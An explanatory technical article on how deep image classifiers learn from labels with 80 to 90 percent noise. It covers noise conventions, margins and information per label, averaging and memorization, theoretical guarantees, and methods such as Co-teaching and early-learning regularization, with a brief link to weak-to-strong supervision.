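# Deep image classifiers trained on extremely noisy labels, and what they show about near-chance supervision

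## What 80 and 90 percent label noise mean

Learning with noisy labels means training a classifier when some of the training examples carry the wrong label. Real datasets contain such errors because crowd workers mislabel pictures, search engines return the wrong pictures for a query, and experts disagree. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites error rates between 8.0 and 38.5 percent for real datasets. In many experiments, researchers insert the errors themselves so that they know exactly which labels are wrong. They can also raise the error rate well above 38.5 percent.

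Deep neural networks still learn to classify images when researchers replace 80 or even 90 percent of the training labels at random. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reported 76.0 percent accuracy at 90 percent noise, where guessing gives 10 percent. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) lists 89.4 percent for a method named UNICON and 88.2 percent for its own method. However, "90 percent noise" has two meanings in this literature, and under one of them no method could beat guessing.

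### Noisy training labels, clean test labels

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 finer classes in 20 groups of five, with 500 training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Researchers treat the original labels of both sets as correct.

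The labels are corrupted once, before training. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, write a fixed file of noisy labels for each dataset, noise type, noise rate and random seed, and then train every method on the same file. This matters because a network trains for many epochs, or passes over the training set (300 in DivideMix). If the noise were redrawn every epoch, each image would get 300 randomly drawn labels, and the most frequent would usually be correct. With a fixed file, each image has one label, and a wrong label stays wrong in every epoch. A large network can eventually fit these wrong labels one by one. Researchers call this memorization, and it is the main problem in these experiments.

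A network can score far higher than the accuracy of its training labels because the test labels stay clean. In the 90 percent setting of DivideMix, only 19 percent of the training labels are correct. If the experimenters corrupted the test labels in the same way, a perfect classifier would agree with about 19 percent of them. The clean test measures whether the network learned the ten classes, which is separate from how well it reproduces its training labels. A network that reproduces those labels perfectly has failed, because it has reproduced the wrong ones too.

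Papers in this field often give two accuracies per experiment. Fan and Li define "best" as the highest test accuracy of any checkpoint during training and "last" as the average over the final ten epochs. When Li and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 with half the labels replaced, its best accuracy was 79.4 percent and its last accuracy was 57.9 percent, because the network first learned the classes and then lost accuracy as it memorized the noisy labels. DivideMix reached 94.6 and 94.4 percent on the same labels. Best accuracy overstates how well a method works in practice, because nobody can find the best epoch without clean labels to test on. Someone who has only noisy data and trains to the end gets roughly the last accuracy.

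### Kinds of wrong label

A transition matrix describes how the experimenter corrupts the labels. It has one row for each true class and one column for each possible label, and the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of class i gets label j. Each row adds up to 100 percent. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that images of each class get the correct label.

The table below uses four of the CIFAR-10 classes and an error rate of 30 percent. Each cell gives one row of a matrix, as the percentages of images that end up labeled cat, dog, deer and horse, in that order.

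| True class | Symmetric | Pair-flip | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70, 30, 0, 0 | 70, 30, 0, 0 |
| dog | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 0, 70, 30, 0 | 30, 70, 0, 0 |
| deer | 10, 10, 70, 10 | 0, 0, 70, 30 | 0, 0, 70, 30 |
| horse | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 30, 0, 0, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 100 |

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the classes, regardless of what the image shows. Nearly all the 80 and 90 percent results use it. Pair-flip noise sends all the errors of a class to one fixed other class. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses it to imitate labelers who confuse only very similar classes, though its matrix moves each class's errors to the next class in the list, whether or not the two are similar.

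Asymmetric noise also depends on the true class, but its errors go to classes that look alike. On CIFAR-10 the standard mapping, as *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) gives it, turns trucks into automobiles, birds into airplanes and deer into horses, and swaps cats with dogs. Only five of the ten classes lose labels this way, so "40 percent asymmetric noise" on CIFAR-10 means that 20 percent of all labels are wrong (arithmetic). Li and colleagues go no higher than 40 percent, because above 50 percent certain classes become impossible to tell apart: once most cats carry the label dog and most dogs the label cat, the data fit the swapped naming better than the true one. (Usage varies here. Fan and Li apply the word "pair" to this mapping of similar classes.)

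In all of these schemes, two images of the same class have the same probability of being mislabeled. Instance-dependent noise gives each image its own probabilities. To generate it, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, train a classifier on clean data and run it on each training image. They remove the true class and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which gives a list of plausible mistakes for that image. Then they draw an error rate for the image from a bell curve around the intended average, and with that probability they replace the true label with one from the list. If a blurry cat that resembles a dog is relabeled, it will usually be labeled a dog. An older method picks the wrong labels by projecting an image's features onto random directions, but Ma and colleagues object that the resulting errors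 may not resemble those of human experts. With either method, the errors correlate with something visible in the image, so a network can learn them as if they were part of the task.

### Two conventions for the same percentage

"80 percent symmetric noise" can mean that the experimenter picks 80 percent of the images and redraws their labels from all the classes. Some of the redrawn labels then land on the true class by luck. This is the replacement convention. Under the flip convention, the experimenter changes 80 percent of the labels to a different class, and all of those are wrong. Write r for the noise rate and K for the number of classes:

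| | Correct label | Each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 − r + r/K | r/K |
| Flip | 1 − r | r/(K − 1) |

The flip rate is the replacement rate multiplied by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*). For ten classes, 90 percent replacement equals 81 percent flip, and 80 percent replacement equals 72 percent flip. The difference hardly matters at low rates, where 20 percent replacement is 18 percent flip, but at high rates it determines whether the task is possible. With ten classes and 90 percent flip, the correct label and every wrong one each have probability 10 percent, so the labels carry no information about the images. The paper therefore requires a flip rate below (K − 1)/K. UNICON's 89.4 percent, like any other CIFAR-10 result that beats guessing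 at a nominal 90 percent noise, must come from replacement noise or from training that somehow included clean labels.

Researchers have known about this ambiguity for years but still make mistakes with it. *NLNL* (2019) introduced the names "symm-inc", for a draw that includes the true class, and "symm-exc", for one that excludes it, and used both in different tables. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) gives the right formula for each. But *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes both variants and gives r/(K − 1) for both. Ma and colleagues use the same formula for a draw that includes the true class, and their probabilities do not generally add up to one.

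This confusion also affects comparisons between methods. Fan and Li define symmetric noise by the flip convention, but their results table lists DivideMix at 95.7, 94.4 and 92.9 percent for 20, 50 and 80 percent noise. Li and colleagues tested DivideMix under both conventions and obtained those numbers under replacement. If Fan and Li's own runs followed their definition, the 80 percent column compares networks trained on labels that are 20 percent correct with networks trained on labels that are 28 percent correct.

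### Margin

The task is feasible with only 19 percent correct labels because the other 81 percent are spread across nine wrong classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. After 90 percent of the labels are replaced at random, about 950 of these images are labeled cat and about 450 carry each of the nine other labels, so the correct label is still about twice as common as any other.

The useful quantity is therefore the margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. Under replacement, the r/K terms cancel and the margin is 1 − r, regardless of the number of classes. Under the flip convention, it is 1 − r − r/(K − 1). As long as the margin is positive, a network that learned the label probabilities exactly would classify every image correctly. For a cat, it would output 19 percent for cat and 9 percent for each other class,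 so its top prediction would be cat.

There is a tidier way to see this, which Lemire Paquin and colleagues set out. The average loss on labels with replacement noise splits into two parts:

loss on noisy labels = (1 − r) × loss on clean labels + (r/K) × sum of the losses over all K possible labels

The clean task remains in the formula, scaled down by the factor 1 − r, which is the margin again. The other term does not depend on the true class. For some loss functions, called symmetric, that term is constant, so with unlimited data the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best one on the clean labels. The common cross-entropy loss lacks this property, and real datasets are finite. Still, the formula shows why symmetric noise does only mild damage even at 90 percent: it weakens the signal without pulling the network toward any particular wrong answer.

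Han and colleagues explain why 45 percent pair-flip noise is harder than 50 percent symmetric noise, despite having fewer wrong labels, in terms of the margin, though they don't use that word. In their example with five classes, the correct label leads by 10 percentage points in the pair-flip case (55 against 45) and by 37.5 in the symmetric case (50 against 12.5).

### Information per label

Two sets of labels can have the same margin and still differ a great deal in how much one can learn from them. Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the amount by which seeing the label reduces one's uncertainty about the true class, on average, in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and naming one of two takes 1 bit. For symmetric noise, with c for the probability of the correct label and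 w for that of each wrong one, the information is

log₂ K + c log₂ c + (K − 1) w log₂ w

With c = 0.19, w = 0.09 and K = 10, this comes to 3.322 − 3.269, or about 0.053 bits. All the values in the next table are calculated from the formulas above.

| Labels | Correct | Most likely wrong class | Margin (points) | Bits per label | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% replacement | 28% | 8% | 20 | 0.184 | 3.32 |
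| CIFAR-10, 80% flip | 20% | 8.9% | 11.1 | 0.064 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% replacement | 19% | 9% | 10 | 0.053 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% flip | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair-flip | 55% | 45% | 10 | 2.33 | 3.32 |
| Two classes, 90% replacement | 55% | 45% | 10 | 0.007 | 1 |

Flipping 80 percent of labels is close to replacing 90 percent of them. Despite the same stated percentage, labels with 80 percent flip noise carry only about a third as much information as labels with 80 percent replacement noise.

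The last row is the two-class counterpart of the well-known CIFAR-10 setting in which 90 percent of the labels are replaced. If 90 percent of the labels on a balanced two-class task are redrawn at random, half of the redrawn labels are correct, so overall accuracy is 55 percent. This near-chance supervisor has the same 10-point margin as the CIFAR-10 one, but each of its labels carries only about a seventh as much information as a CIFAR-10 label.

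The reason is where the errors go. Take a hundred images of cats at 90 percent replacement and compare the number of cat labels with the number of dog labels. One expects 19 against 9. The other 72 labels go to the remaining classes and do not disturb this comparison. The lead of 10 has a standard deviation of about 5, so it will usually be visible. In the two-class task all hundred labels fall on one side or the other, 55 against 45 on average, and the same lead of 10 has a standard deviation of about 10. It takes nearly four times as many labels to see it equally clearly. (The ten-class learner does have nine such comparisons to win, which takes back part of the advantage.)

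Under pair-flip noise at 45 percent, each label carries 2.33 bits even though the margin is also 10 points. Nearly all of that information comes from narrowing ten classes down to two, which requires the learner to know which classes go together. The label adds 0.007 bits about which of the two is correct, the same as in the last row.

None of these numbers limits a network's accuracy, because the network learns from the combined labels of images that look alike. With 90 percent of labels replaced, 50,000 images carry about 2,640 bits of information about the true classes, theoretically equivalent to about 795 clean labels. The two-class set carries about 360 bits, equivalent to 360 clean labels. These equivalences compare only the amount of information. Clean labels are also known to be correct, while the correct labels in the noisy set are not identified.

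### Labels from a weaker model

In the image experiments a random number generator makes the errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a case where a model makes them. Their concern was that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and as a stand-in they let a small language model supervise a large one. They train the small model on correct labels for some task and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They then train the large model on those labels. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. If the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, that is weak-to-strong generalization, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of it there is:

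PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor scores 55 percent, the ceiling is 95 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student closes half the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Burns and colleagues turned all 22 of their language tasks into two-class tasks with roughly balanced classes, so a near-chance supervisor on those tasks belongs in the bottom row of the table above.

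Such a supervisor matches the noisy CIFAR-10 labels in margin, but a weak model's errors depend on the input, and Burns and colleagues call these much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A labeler can be 55 percent accurate because it is right 55 percent of the time on every input, or because it is always right on 55 percent of the inputs and always wrong on the rest. The correct label has a positive margin on every input only in the first case. The CIFAR-10 results therefore suggest that a strong model would do well with such a supervisor only if the weak-to-strong setting shares the features that made the image experiments succeed.

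## Ordinary training on heavily diluted labels

Networks can learn from very noisy labels even when the training does nothing special about the noise. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained standard image classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss on labels barely better than chance. On MNIST, a dataset of small gray images of the ten handwritten digits, their best network classified 91 percent of the clean test images correctly after training on labels that were about 10.9 percent correct. Purely random labels would be 10 percent correct.

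Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct label on every training image and, for each of these examples, added α more with labels drawn at random from all the classes. On CIFAR-10, α = 10 means 50,000 correct labels and 500,000 random ones. This gives the same proportions as replacing a fraction α/(1 + α) of the labels with random ones, which is about 91 percent when α = 10. But the 50,000 correct labels remain however much noise is added, whereas replacing 90 percent of the labels would leave only 5,000 untouched.

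The table gives the highest noise level they tried on each dataset. The three middle columns are arithmetic.

| Dataset | α | Equivalent replacement rate | Correct labels | Each wrong label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83.3% | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top-5) |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and "top-5" counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked, which is an easier test than the other two. The labels are also easier to learn from than one would expect from the 83 percent, because the correct label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one.

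Larger networks were more robust to the noisy labels. On MNIST at α = 100, a single-layer perceptron reached 40 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for a four-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network (ResNet) lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four or six layers. This may seem surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to memorize wrong labels.

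Rolnick and colleagues adjusted their training for the noise in one way. They tried four learning rates at every noise level and kept the one that performed best, and identifying the best rate requires clean labels.

### Why random labels cancel out

A network trains on small batches of examples. The gradient for each batch gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the loss on that batch. Suppose an untrained network is given a picture of a cat and assigns 10 percent to each of ten classes. Under cross-entropy, the label "cat" pushes the score for cat up by 0.9 and the other nine scores down by 0.1 each. If the same picture instead has ten labels, one for each class, every score goes up once by 0.9 and down nine times by 0.1, for a total of zero. If it also has an eleventh label, the correct one, the net push comes entirely from that label.

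Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 examples. At α = 10, that works out to about 12 guaranteed correct labels and 116 random ones per batch, and at α = 100, usually one or two guaranteed correct ones. In a real batch, the random labels never cancel out exactly, but their net effect on the gradient points in a different direction from batch to batch. The effect of the correct labels points in a consistent direction, so it adds up over thousands of batches. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a smaller effective batch size, because a noisy batch of 128 gives only as clear a direction as a much smaller clean batch would.

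Rolnick and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating an infinitely large batch, in which the random labels cancel perfectly. The average loss is then the one for replacement noise with r = α/(1 + α). It gives weight 1/(1 + α) to the loss on the correct label and weight α/(1 + α) to the average loss over all K labels. This loss can be computed from clean data, so they used it to train a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST without any noisy labels. Accuracy did not fall as α rose. They conclude that, with large batches, noise shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

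This is exactly true only while the network's outputs are all equal. Once they differ, the average over all labels also pulls them back toward equality, though not toward any particular wrong class.

Their other two experiments on this point also fit the explanation. With real noisy labels, the same two-layer network was more robust to noise as the batch size rose from 32 to 256. When they trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate fell as the noise rose. A rate of 1 was best for clean labels but made training unstable with noisy ones. Smaller steps have much the same effect as larger batches, because the network averages over more examples before its weights change much.

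Another of their experiments, however, shows that averaging within a batch can't be the whole explanation. They diluted CIFAR-10 with images from other sources, again with random CIFAR-10 labels, and trained a six-layer network. Photographs from CIFAR-100 did only about half as much damage as mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, and images of random pixels did none at any noise level. If the only problem were that random labels outnumber correct ones in a batch, random pixels should have done as much damage as photographs. The damage seems to come from wrong labels on images that resemble the test images.

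Drory, Avidan and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this better in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (2018). They found that a convolutional network's outputs for a test image roughly match the mix of labels on the most similar training images. When 30 percent of CIFAR-10 labels were replaced, for instance, the outputs were near 73 percent for the true class and 3 percent for each other class. On this account, the network goes wrong only where a wrong label is the most common one in the neighborhood. This rarely happens with random errors, which are spread thinly over many neighborhoods and classes, but happens easily when errors cluster on similar images. Drory and colleagues work out the mathematics for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which takes a vote among similar training examples, and treat the result as a first approximation for networks.

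The two explanations are compatible. Gradient cancellation describes how training averages the labels, and Drory and colleagues describe which labels get averaged together.

### The cost in data

Averaging requires many labels. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST at α = 10, and about 10,000 at α = 50. They report that the requirement grows slightly faster than in proportion to α. Beyond the threshold, more data improves accuracy only a little.

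Each clean label comes with α random ones, so the total is 22,000 labels at α = 10 and 510,000 at α = 50, about 23 times as many. A simple averaging argument predicts nearly the same increase. The correct label's lead over any wrong one is 1/(1 + α) of all labels, and the random fluctuation in the average of N labels shrinks as 1/√N. To keep the lead the same size relative to the fluctuation, N has to grow as (1 + α)², which is 21.5 times as large at α = 50 as at α = 10.

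Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general version. They define the relative signal strength κ, which compares the lead of the best class under the noisy labels with its lead under clean ones. For symmetric noise it equals 1/(1 + α), or 1 − r. They show that a classifier trained as if the noise did not exist ends up above the lowest possible error by at most about

(1/κ) × √(V/n)

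where n is the number of labels and V measures how flexible the classifier is. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. Halving κ therefore takes four times as many labels to get the same guarantee. A two-class supervisor that is right 55 percent of the time on every input has κ = 0.1, so it takes about a hundred times as many labels as a perfect supervisor would (arithmetic).

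### Errors that favor particular classes

Real labelers do not spread their mistakes evenly, so Rolnick and colleagues also tried structured noise. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST at α = 20 and made some wrong labels more common than others. A parameter δ sets how common the leading wrong label is relative to the correct one. At δ = 0 all wrong labels are equally common, and at δ = 1 the leading wrong label is as common as the correct one. The more common wrong labels were the digits the network most easily confused with the true one in one version, the digits it least easily confused in another, and randomly chosen digits in a third.

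Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. Favoring random digits hurt accuracy only slightly more than favoring confusable ones. So at α = 20, the network could learn from non-uniform errors as long as the correct label kept a small lead over each wrong label.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if each image clearly belongs to one class, as most digits do, noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged exactly when the correct label is the most likely one for every image. If some images are ambiguous, this condition is too weak. An image that is 51 percent likely to be a wolf and 49 percent likely to be a dog can be classified as a dog if the errors favor "dog" even slightly. Symmetric noise is the only kind guaranteed to leave the best classifier unchanged on every task.

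Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that in all their experiments the wrong label could depend on the true class but never on the individual image, and that nobody chose the errors to mislead the classifier. They also note that clean labels always work better than the same number of noisy ones.

### Several labels for the same image

Most of the extra examples in these experiments are repeats of the same images. Rolnick and colleagues gave each image its correct label once and a new random label every other time it appeared. At α = 10, a CIFAR-10 image therefore appears about eleven times, once with its correct label and about ten times with a random one. This resembles asking eleven labelers who make independent mistakes, one of whom is certain to be right.

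Repetition helps in two ways. First, it allows a vote among an image's eleven labels. By calculation, the winner would be correct about 27 percent of the time with ties broken at random, a modest gain over the 18 percent for a single label. Second, and more importantly, repetition makes memorization much harder. A network cannot fit eleven conflicting labels for one image, so the best it can do on the training data is reproduce their proportions, which lean toward the correct class on average. When each image has one fixed label, there is no such conflict to prevent memorization.

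Ordinary training does far worse in the standard setting with one label per image. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet this way for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, as a baseline for DivideMix:

| Labels replaced | Correct training labels (arithmetic) | Best accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| 80% | 28% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| 90% | 19% | 42.7% | 16.8% |

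In every row, the last accuracy is within about three points of the share of correct training labels. A network would score about that much if it memorized its training labels and gave each test image the label of one similar training image. Because it would copy single labels instead of averaging many, it would get almost no benefit from the correct label's lead over the other labels.

At 90 percent replacement, the label proportions are nearly the same as in Rolnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, but accuracy peaks at 42.7 percent and ends at 16.8 percent, compared with 85 percent in theirs. Memorization accounts for the fall from 42.7 to 16.8, but probably not for most of the gap between 42.7 and 85, since accuracy peaks before memorization has had its full effect. Rolnick and colleagues also had 550,000 labels, of which 50,000 were guaranteed correct, while Li and colleagues had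 50,000, of which about 5,000 were left untouched. The averaging argument strongly favors the larger set. Rolnick and colleagues also used a much deeper network and tuned the learning rate to the noise. How much each difference contributed can't be determined from these results.

Rolnick and colleagues tested whether the method depends on repeating images. They diluted 2,500 correctly labeled MNIST digits either by repeating the same images with random labels or by adding other MNIST images, each used only once. The results were essentially identical, which is good evidence that on MNIST the method doesn't depend on repetition. But this check can't go beyond α = 23, far below the α = 100 of the main result, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images (57,500 unused images / 2,500 = 23). Digits are also much easier to learn than photographs, and a network can learn them in a few epochs,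 before it has memorized much.

Zhu and colleagues' MNIST experiment supports the same reading. They gave each image a single label, changed 80 percent of the labels to a wrong digit, and trained a small convolutional network for only ten epochs. It reached 91.3 percent accuracy, so MNIST does not need repeated labels. CIFAR-10 evidently needs repeated labels, more data or some defense against memorization when training is long.

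Repeated labels with independent errors may be hard to get from a weak supervisor, because a weak model that labels the same input eleven times will tend to repeat its mistake.

### A guarantee for unlimited data

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that ordinary training can succeed at any level of symmetric noise below the level at which labels become useless. The theorem covers networks that are consistent, meaning that their estimated label probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows without limit. If such a network trains on labels from K classes with a flip rate below (K − 1)/K, its error approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for a given input and has the lowest possible average error.

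For two classes the threshold is 50 percent. In replacement terms, the theorem covers every rate below 100 percent, whatever the number of classes.

The proof is short. Let f be the flip rate and p the probability that an image belongs to a certain class. The probability that its noisy label names that class is

q = (1 − f − f/(K − 1)) × p + f/(K − 1)

The factor in front of p is the margin under the flip convention. As long as it is positive, the noisy-label probabilities q rank the classes in the same order as the clean-label probabilities p. A network that has learned q well enough will therefore pick the same class as one that had learned p, even if f is unknown. Cross-entropy works here even though it is not one of the symmetric losses that Lemire Paquin and colleagues discuss, because the argument depends only on the order of the estimated probabilities.

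For two classes, this result goes back to Lugosi (1992), which Priebe and colleagues extend. Lugosi also shows that if one class is mislabeled more often than the other, the classifier's error can stay above the minimum even with unlimited data. Substituting mislabeling rates of 45 and 35 percent into the formula gives an upper limit of three times the lowest possible error. This limit rises quickly near 50 percent, so a near-chance supervisor with a slight bias toward one answer can substantially increase errors on ambiguous inputs.

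The theorem holds only asymptotically, in the limit of unlimited data, which leaves out most of what makes the problem hard in practice. It does not give the number of labels required, which by Zhu and colleagues' bound grows with 1/κ² and so increases without limit as the noise approaches the threshold. It also assumes consistency, and a network that has memorized its labels is not consistent, because it assigns nearly 100 percent probability to whichever label each picture happened to get. Consistency has been proved for networks with more parameters than training examples, but Priebe and colleagues note that the proofs require a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. Li and colleagues' network ended at 16.8 percent accuracy with a flip rate of 81 percent, which is well inside the range the theorem covers.

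Priebe and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell only slowly until the noise neared the threshold. They did not enforce consistency in these runs, but they trained for just three epochs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. Stopping that early itself protects against memorization, so the experiments are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that noisy labels need no special treatment.

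Later work has refined the theory more than it has removed these conditions. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove that when errors in two-class labels depend on the input, ignoring the noise is about as good as any method in the worst case, but the worst-case error cannot fall below a floor proportional to the noise level. Zhu and colleagues tested the threshold with a small MNIST network, which reached 84.9 percent accuracy with 85 percent of the labels wrong but only 9.1 percent with 90 percent wrong. A 50-layer ResNet that they trained from start to finish on noisy CIFAR-10 labels overfitted, and they recommend against training a large network that way.

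Zhu and colleagues ran a two-class test that comes close to a near-chance supervisor with purely random errors. They drew 200 points from each of two overlapping clouds in the plane, flipped 45 percent of the labels, and fitted a logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line. Accuracy averaged 83.3 percent over five trials, compared with 92.1 percent on clean labels. But the trials ranged from 59.8 to 92.6 percent, so 400 labels were too few to fit even a straight line reliably at this noise level. Two of the five rows in their table are identical, so there may have been only four separate runs. With half the labels flipped, the average was still 65.1 percent, even though such labels contain no information.

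## Co-teaching and selection by small loss

In Li and colleagues' ordinary training runs on very noisy CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell sharply. Near the peak, the network's predictions differed from many of the wrong labels it later memorized. Co-teaching uses the network's losses in that early phase to estimate which labels are wrong, and leaves those images out of training.

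### Shared patterns first, individual labels later

The method is based on two findings from 2017, which Patel and Sastry (2021) describe in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*. Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks can fit completely random labels with zero training error. Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy labels learn simple patterns first and fit the noise later.

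Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked the mislabeled images separately while training a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent label noise. At first the network predicted the true class for many of these images, but later it predicted the wrong labels.

This happens because the strength with which each example pushes on the network changes during training. The push toward a label is one minus the probability that the network already gives it. At the start this is about 0.9 for every image, so the network moves in the direction that most examples share. Later, a correctly labeled cat that the network rates 95 percent likely to be a cat pushes with a strength of only 0.05. A cat labeled "truck", which the network rates 1 percent likely to be a truck, pushes with 0.99, about twenty times as hard. The mislabeled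 images then dominate the gradient, and a large enough network fits them one by one.

Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with two classes also moves first toward the correct boundary and eventually memorizes every noisy label, for any replacement rate below 100 percent. The result therefore covers a near-chance supervisor whose errors are random, at least in an idealized setting with two tight clusters of points and a number of dimensions comparable to the number of examples.

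How soon memorization begins depends on the training schedule. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, trained networks on MNIST at constant learning rates. With enough epochs, a network trained with mean absolute error overfitted the wrong labels, even though this symmetric loss should in theory tolerate symmetric noise. Either raising or lowering the learning rate made ordinary cross-entropy look robust.

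### Early-learning regularization

Liu and colleagues use the early phase without selecting any images. Their method, early-learning regularization (ELR), keeps a running average t of the network's past output probabilities for each training image. It then adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of log(1 − p·t)

Here p is the network's current output for the image, p·t is the sum over all classes of the product of the two probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term gets smaller as the current output agrees more confidently with the earlier ones. If a cat is labeled "truck" but the network's earlier outputs favored "cat", the term pushes the output toward "cat" and offsets the pull of the wrong label. For a correctly labeled cat, the term maintains a push toward "cat" that would otherwise fade.

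With 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced, ELR reached 73.9 percent accuracy, compared with 53.8 percent for ordinary training of the same kind of network. Changing only the learning-rate schedule raised ELR's accuracy to 80.7 percent. A larger version, ELR+, reached 91.1 percent at 80 percent noise and 75.2 percent at 90 percent noise. ELR+ adds a second network, an average of the network's weights over time, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. These additions account for much of the improvement. In Liu and colleagues' tests at 80 percent noise, accuracy rose from 72.5 percent with none of the three to 88.6 percent with all of them.

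### How Co-teaching works

The cross-entropy loss on an image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the image's label. A probability of 40 percent gives a loss of 0.92, and a probability of 2 percent gives a loss of 3.9. During the early phase of training, images with correct labels tend to have smaller losses than those with wrong labels. Small-loss selection therefore trains the network only on the images with the smallest losses.

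Han and colleagues do this with two networks at once:

1. Start two networks of the same design from different random weights.
2. Draw a mini-batch of 128 images and compute each network's loss on every image.
3. Let each network pick the share R(T) of the batch on which its loss is smallest.
4. Update each network on the images that the other one picked.
5. After each epoch T, lower R(T) according to the schedule below, until it reaches one minus the noise rate.

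The fraction of each batch that a network trains on at epoch T is R(T) = 1 − ε × min(T/10, 1), where ε is the noise rate, which the method takes as known. With half the labels wrong, R is 75 percent at epoch 5 and 50 percent, or 64 of 128 images, from epoch 10 until training ends at epoch 200. The early epochs can use nearly all the images because the networks have not started to memorize the wrong labels.

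If a single network selects its own training images and picks a mislabeled one, training on it lowers the image's loss, which makes the network more likely to pick it again. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this selection bias in *Jump-teaching*. It affects the "self-paced" version of MentorNet, an earlier selection method, which Han and colleagues used for comparison.

In Co-teaching, when one network picks an image with a wrong label, it passes that image to the other network. The two networks started from different weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes, and the second may still have a large loss on that image. If so, it is less likely to pass the error back. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers. They offer it as an intuition and leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

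### Results at 50 percent noise

The title of the Co-teaching paper describes robust training with "extremely noisy labels", by which Han and colleagues meant 45 percent pair-flip noise and 50 percent symmetric noise. They used the flip convention, so with symmetric noise half the labels are correct and each wrong class gets 5.6 percent. The correct class therefore leads each wrong class by 44 percentage points, compared with 10 points when 90 percent of the labels are replaced.

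These are their accuracies at 50 percent symmetric noise, averaged over the last ten epochs:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from selecting images at all. On CIFAR-10, MentorNet's single network already gains 22 points over ordinary training, and Co-teaching gains only 3 more. On MNIST at this noise level, the labels that the two methods selected were about equally accurate. (The exchange helped much more under pair-flip noise.)

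Correcting for label noise sometimes worked better than selecting small-loss examples. With 20 percent symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a method that estimates the transition matrix and uses it to correct the network's outputs scored 84.6 percent, compared with 82.3 for Co-teaching. On CIFAR-100 at 50 percent noise, the two were nearly tied.

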